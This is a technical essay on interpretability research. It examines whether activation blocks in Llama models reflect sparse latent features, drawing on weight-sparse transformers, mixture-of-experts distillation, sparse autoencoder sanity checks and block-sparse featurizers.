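Networks may become simpler if they are trained with few nonzero weights from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models in which most weights were zero. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss. Removing a circuit from a sparse model severely damaged performance on its task, even with the rest of the network intact. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the claim of interpretability to single weights.

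The comparison counts links between nodes, and sparse models have fewer links everywhere, so part of the difference could arise as it did in the pruned vision transformer. However, removing the circuits damages the model, which is evidence that they matter. Siyu Zhang suggests that training can organise a network's computation around sparsity, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation already organised in some other way. Nobody seems to have tested this by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start.

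Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also found that models with sparser weights had sparser activations in the residual stream, from which the input activations come. Blocks in input coordinates would be more plausible in such a model, because a neuron with few input weights depends on only a few coordinates. Llama was trained without a sparsity constraint on its weights, so its matrices can combine all 4,096 coordinates.

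Researchers may still be able to find simpler parts in a model after ordinary training. Siyu Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) rewrote the weights of trained language models as products of sparse matrices and found smaller circuits that reproduced the models equally well. This rewriting creates new units, whereas pruning keeps the original neurons and coordinates. A model like Llama may therefore divide more cleanly along directions that a table of its coordinates doesn't show.

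## Are the activations built from sparse latent features?

Feed-forward inputs are probably built, at least in part, from sparse latent features, but the best evidence comes from small models and from an experiment without pruning. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) tested whether ordinary feed-forward layers behave like mixtures of experts. Collections of tiny experts, with only a few active at a time, approximated layers from three language models unusually well on real input activations. They had almost no advantage on random inputs with the same mean and correlations. Sparse latent features would explain this difference, but they need not produce blocks of coordinates.

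### Dictionary sparsity

A dictionary here is a fixed list of *m* directions in activation space. Activations are dictionary-sparse if every activation vector is a weighted sum of at most *k* of these directions, where *k* is small. The list can be longer than the number of coordinates, as in superposition. Boix-Adsera expects such a list to exist because sparse autoencoders, which are used to search for one, succeed at reconstructing activations. Real activations fit the definition only approximately.

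Coordinate blocks are a special case of dictionary sparsity. Without its noise, the block-plus-noise model has a dictionary of the 4,096 coordinate axes, and each token uses about 205 of them. The model allows only 20 sets of axes, whereas dictionary sparsity in general allows any small set of directions, which need not be axes. Activations can therefore be dictionary-sparse without having blocks.

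Boix-Adsera proved two theorems about how this structure affects a mixture of experts. In the first, the inputs lack the structure because their *d* coordinates are drawn independently from a normal distribution. The mixture's task is to return its input unchanged. Its error is at least a fixed amount if fewer than d/2 neurons are active at a time and there are at most e^(cd) possible combinations of experts, for some constant *c*.

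Each active neuron depends on the input only through one weighted sum. For inputs that activate the same experts, the output depends on fewer than d/2 of these sums, so the mixture loses at least half of the input's directions. The choice of experts could compensate only if it narrowed down the input very precisely. High-dimensional Gaussian data are so spread out that this would take exponentially many combinations of experts.

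In the second theorem the inputs are dictionary-sparse, and the mixture can approximate any linear map *A*. It has one expert, with a single neuron, for each dictionary direction *v_i* (scaled to length 1). The router picks the *k* experts whose directions make up the input *x*, and together they compute

A · Σ v_i (v_i · x)

If the chosen directions are at right angles, the sum is exactly *x* and the output is exactly A · x. Otherwise, Boix-Adsera expects an error of about 1/√d, the typical overlap between two random directions. But when *k* random directions are active, their overlaps add up to a typical relative error of about √(k/d). For 1,024 coordinates and 16 active directions, that is 12.5%, compared with the 3% given by 1/√d.

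Real feed-forward layers aren't linear. Boix-Adsera extends the second theorem to polynomials in which the features interact in simple ways, but no theorem covers the layers of a language model. The first theorem may not cover the mixtures in the experiment either. With 100,000 experts and 64 active, its count of combinations is about e^737, which is under the limit for 1,024 coordinates only if *c* is above 0.72. So the theorems give us a reason to look for this structure, but we need the experiment to find out whether it is there.

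### Replacing a layer with tiny experts

Boix-Adsera used distillation, which trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. The existing networks were the middle feed-forward layers of Pythia-70M, Gemma-3-270M and Pythia-410M. Running Wikipedia text through each model produced about 4 million input vectors for training and 200,000 for testing.

One kind of student was an ordinary dense feed-forward layer, usually narrower than the original. The other had 10,000 or 100,000 experts of one neuron each, and a router that activated *k* of them per token. It also had a shared expert with *k* neurons that was always active. Boix-Adsera compared students with the same number of active neurons, measuring the share of variance in the original layer's outputs that each student failed to reproduce.

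The students with experts did better on real activations in all three models. In Gemma-3-270M and Pythia-410M, some of them matched dense students with 8 times as many active neurons. Boix-Adsera then repeated the training on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, and the advantage nearly vanished.

This control is strong because it preserves every correlation between coordinates, including those in any chain of gradually changing coordinates. Size alone can't explain the result, because the students with experts had far more neurons in total than the dense students on the Gaussian data too.

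Grouping Llama's unpruned coordinates by cosine similarity, as in the heatmaps, can't detect the kind of structure that made the difference in Boix-Adsera's experiment. Cosine similarity between coordinates depends only on their means, variances and correlations. With enough tokens, Gaussian data with the same values of these would give the same similarities as Llama's unpruned activations, and clustering would return the same 20 groups.

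### What the distillation leaves open

Real activations differ from Gaussian ones in more than dictionary sparsity. They also have heavier tails and, because words recur, many near-copies of the same vector. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a student with 100,000 experts could in principle have two for each token. Repeated words probably don't explain the whole advantage, because by the middle of a network context has changed the vectors a lot. Distilling the same layer of an untrained model would show how much of the advantage comes from repeated words, but Boix-Adsera doesn't report this test.

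Counting only active neurons also leaves out the router, which processes the input to choose experts. For 10,000 experts in Pythia-410M, the router has about 2.8 million weights, the same number as 1,400 ordinary neurons. For 100,000 experts, it has the same number of weights as 12,600 neurons, about three times the size of the original layer. The experiment is therefore evidence about the structure of the activations, but it does not show that the layer could run on an eighth of the computation.

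The effect of a shared expert is also hard to interpret. With 256 active neurons in Pythia-70M, students without a shared expert left 2.97% of the variance unexplained, while students that gave it half the neurons left 2.28%. This might mean that part of the layer's computation is common to all tokens. But a router could achieve the same effect by always picking the same experts, so Boix-Adsera suggests that the shared expert just makes training easier.

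Boix-Adsera tested one layer of each of the three models, the largest of which has 410 million parameters, compared with 7 and 8 billion for the two Llama models. The result also doesn't favour 20 large blocks, because the successful students had thousands of one-neuron experts. The students' routers and neurons use weighted sums of all the coordinates, so they could compute the same outputs after any rotation of the inputs, and the experiment can't show whether the original coordinates have any special role.

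### Sparse features without blocks

Activations can be perfectly sparse in latent features and still show nothing when pruned. Take four coordinates and four directions at right angles, known as Hadamard directions, with exactly one active on each token:

| Token | Active direction | Coord. 1 | Coord. 2 | Coord. 3 | Coord. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | second | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
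| C | third | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| D | fourth | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |

Every entry has size 2, so a threshold removes either everything or nothing. The cosine similarity between any two coordinates is zero, so clustering has no basis for grouping them. Yet a mixture of four one-neuron experts could copy these inputs with only one expert active, while a dense layer would need all four neurons. Boix-Adsera uses the same example, rotated so that the directions lie along the coordinate axes. Each token then has a single non-zero entry, and the blocks are perfect.

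Pruning can be misleading when two directions are active together. The first and second add up to (4, 0, 4, 0), and the third and fourth to (4, 0, −4, 0), so only coordinates 1 and 3 survive in both cases. In a heatmap of absolute values, these tokens would appear in the same block, although they share no latent feature.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose 400 coordinates all respond to how common a token is, and each also has independent noise with the same variance as that response. Any two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so clustering would tend to group them, and very common or very rare tokens would have their largest values in that group. The block would be real but would reflect one graded property of tokens. If some coordinates responded more strongly than others, clustering into 20 groups might split them into several blocks.

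Word length is one such broad factor. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that it is mainly what the direction of greatest variation in Gemma-2-2B's layer-0 activations reflects. The paper looked for regular patterns of meaning, such as the step from "man" to "woman" matching the step from "king" to "queen", and at first found mostly noise. Removing word length and other distracting directions made these patterns much clearer. Llama's blocks are also clearest in layer 0, so it would be sensible to check word length and frequency there.

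### Do latent features form groups?

If blocks of coordinates reflected groups of latent features, we would expect the features to form groups. Researchers have found some such groups among the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. In May 2026, however, *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* still described this kind of shared structure as largely unexamined.

Li, Michaud and colleagues studied an autoencoder with about 16,000 features in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They counted two features as co-occurring if both were active within the same stretch of 256 tokens, and applied spectral clustering to the correlations between features. When they asked for two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three groups, the prose group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

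Two of their checks would also be useful for the Llama heatmaps. The first compared the groups with the labels of the source documents, which the clustering had not used. The second tested whether features that occur together have similar directions. In the second check, the agreement was 954 standard deviations above its level with shuffled labels, and a classifier could predict a held-out feature's group from its direction. With 16,000 features, though, even a weak relationship can be many standard deviations from chance. Because they counted features over 256 tokens at a time, the groups describe topics or genres more than the content of single tokens.

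Finer groups seem to exist in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models in the block study. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that its layer-19 activations for days, colours or temperatures lie along curved, low-dimensional shapes. Moving activations from the centre for Wednesday to the one for Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly. Autoencoders used separate features for separate parts of these shapes.

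To put the pieces back together, they compared five measures of similarity, using three features for each of three concepts. Two measures gave clear blocks along the diagonal of the table of similarities: how often one feature is active when another is, and the couplings in an Ising model, which comes from physics. The similarity of the features' directions failed, and so did the ordinary correlation of their activation sizes. The Ising model sets *s_i* to 1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if it isn't, and gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

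exp( Σ J_ij · s_i · s_j + Σ h_i · s_i )

where the first sum runs over all pairs of features. The number *h_i* absorbs how often feature *i* is active in general, and *J_ij* measures its direct link to feature *j*, with the other features taken into account. This matters because, as Bhalla and colleagues warn, raw co-activation mixes features that describe the same thing with concepts that merely tend to appear together. Features that are always active co-occur with everything. The cosine similarities behind the Llama heatmaps have the same weakness.

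Features in one group may also rarely be active on the same token. Few tokens mean both Wednesday and Friday, so features for the two days would have a strongly negative coupling even though they belong to one concept. But block structure in a table of activations requires coordinates that are large on the same tokens.

Bhalla and colleagues searched all of an autoencoder's features without using labels. They recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for measurement error in scientific text. But they call this kind of search unreliable because many features respond to a mixture of things.

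Other studies give weaker support. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports 141 groups of co-active features across 18 layers of a transformer trained on gene activity. It argues that random co-activation wouldn't produce such well-separated groups, but Guimerà and colleagues showed that clustering can find apparent modules even in random networks, so the claim needs a comparison with shuffled data. *From Messy Shelves to Master Librarians* (Li, Baker and colleagues, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports similarities between five family relations in a synthetic toy model. Similarity averaged about 0.72 for pairs within the nuclear family or within the in-laws, and about 0.18 for pairs across the two groups. With only five relations, randomly assigned labels would match even a perfect split at least one time in ten.

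### Block-sparse featurizers

Instead of grouping features afterwards, one can assume groups from the start. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, did this at Goodfire, an interpretability company, with what they call block-sparse featurizers. In these models a block is a small set of learned directions that switch on together. The aim is to minimise

½ · | x − Σ z_g · D_g |² + λ · (number of active blocks)

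where *D_g* holds the directions of block *g*, *z_g* gives the token's position within that block, and λ sets the price of using another block. In the simplest version, the model computes all the positions, keeps the *k* blocks with the longest *z_g* and sets the others to zero. Only the length of *z_g* counts, so rotating the directions within a block makes no difference. The unit is a subspace, whichever axes one uses to describe it.

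On artificial data built from curves and surfaces, the recovered blocks reproduced 93% to 97% of the variance of each true component, while a standard sparse autoencoder reproduced about 53%. This mainly shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. Fel and colleagues also tested real activations from DINOv3, a vision model, and found that describing them at a given accuracy took less information with blocks than with single directions.

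Goodfire's *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* describes blocks very different from those in the Llama heatmaps. It reports about 32,000 concepts in DINOv3, most of them two- to four-dimensional even when the method allowed 16 dimensions. Several blocks are active at once, and each direction can spread over all the coordinates, whereas each token in the heatmaps belongs to a single group of about 205 coordinates. The paper's results come from vision models, and its researchers, Fel, Kowal and Byun, doubt that block sparsity is right everywhere.

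### Autoencoders find features in untrained models too

Much of the evidence for latent features depends on sparse autoencoders, which can give impressive results even when there is little to find. The best-known example is the experiment by Heap and colleagues with random-weight Pythia models. They suggest that random layers may preserve sparse structure already in the text. If *x* is a sum of a few directions *v_f*, then multiplying it by any matrix *W* gives a sum of equally few directions *W · v_f*. Token embeddings are trivially sparse in a dictionary with one direction per vocabulary item, since only one direction is active at a time. An untrained network's activations can therefore be sparse in this way even though the network has learned nothing.

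Ordinary activations show the same problem. Ye and colleagues tested how well a few hidden activations in Llama-3.1-8B could identify concepts such as sentiment. The score was 0.876 for the trained model and 0.837 for a randomly initialised one.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model trained and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, every learned direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. It nearly matched normal autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), identifying concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). The restriction is looser than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to change. With fixed random directions, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in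 one type of autoencoder.

They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, where some features were much rarer than others, three of four autoencoder types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned the true features.

One reply is that the standard interpretability score is too easy to satisfy. A post titled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* summarises comments by the researchers Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, who said that the random-weight results are valid but partly due to how the scoring works. Heap and colleagues' own data support this. Features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens only in the trained models, and a feature tied to a single word is easy to explain and easy to score well on.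 Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores don't prove that autoencoders learn something from trained models, not that they learn nothing.

Some other measures do separate trained from untrained models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reads categories from signs, as *Bag of Dims* does. In randomly initialised versions of two models, none of 175 categories met its criterion, and 11 did in a randomly initialised version of a third.

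In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations with different random starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in nearly every run, and about 10% reappeared in almost none. When they repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply.

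This test should also detect the partly random autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues. Suppose two runs start from unrelated random directions, and each learned direction keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction. Even if the rest of each learned direction points towards the same true feature, the two learned directions would have a cosine of only 0.36 with each other, well short of a match.

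The unstable features spanned lower-dimensional subspaces that reappeared from run to run, even though the individual directions didn't. In a simulation, 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 others lay in a shared plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time because there are many ways to choose directions within a plane. Since a subspace can be reproducible when its individual features are not, there is reason to compare Llama's blocks with both.

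### What would link a block to a latent feature?

A block that reflects a latent feature should predict something about new text. There are so many features to search that some can match a block by chance. Stable features in GPT-2 were active on about 0.44% of tokens, or four or five tokens in a passage of 1,024. If 32,000 unrelated features were each active on four tokens, about four of them would have all their active tokens in the same one of 20 equal blocks by chance. Researchers should therefore choose the match on one text and test it on another.

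The prediction should also be more accurate than simply assigning each word to its usual block. Otherwise the block may just be a group of recurring words. One could test this by leaving some words out of the first text. If a block represents animals, for example, it should also contain the tokens for an animal that appears only in the second text.

The block's coordinates should also agree with learned directions. For a direction *v* of length 1, agreement can be measured by the sum of v_i² over the block's coordinates, which is the share of the direction that lies inside the block. If the block has 205 of the 4,096 coordinates, a random direction has a share of 5%, give or take half a percentage point, and the best of 32,000 random directions would reach about 7%. A share of 10% would be far above chance but would still leave 90% of the direction outside the block. The directions should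 come from autoencoders trained on the input activations themselves, since the learned gain changes the coordinates, and they should reappear across training runs. An untrained model would again provide a baseline.

Finally, altering the block should have a **specific effect**. Ye and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both used a test called RAVEL, which replaces some of the feature values for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. Checking that other properties stay the same guards against mistaking general damage, like that from noise in T5's neuron experts, for a specific effect.

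Random baselines are needed here too. Editing with completely fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for a trained autoencoder. The random directions scored this high partly because the test learns which features to swap. For Llama, researchers could name the property a block should control, copy the block's values from one token to another, and compare the result with swaps of random groups of coordinates. The random groups should match the block in size and in how far the swap moves the activations. If the block carries the property, its swap should change that property more than the random swaps do, without changing other properties more than they do.
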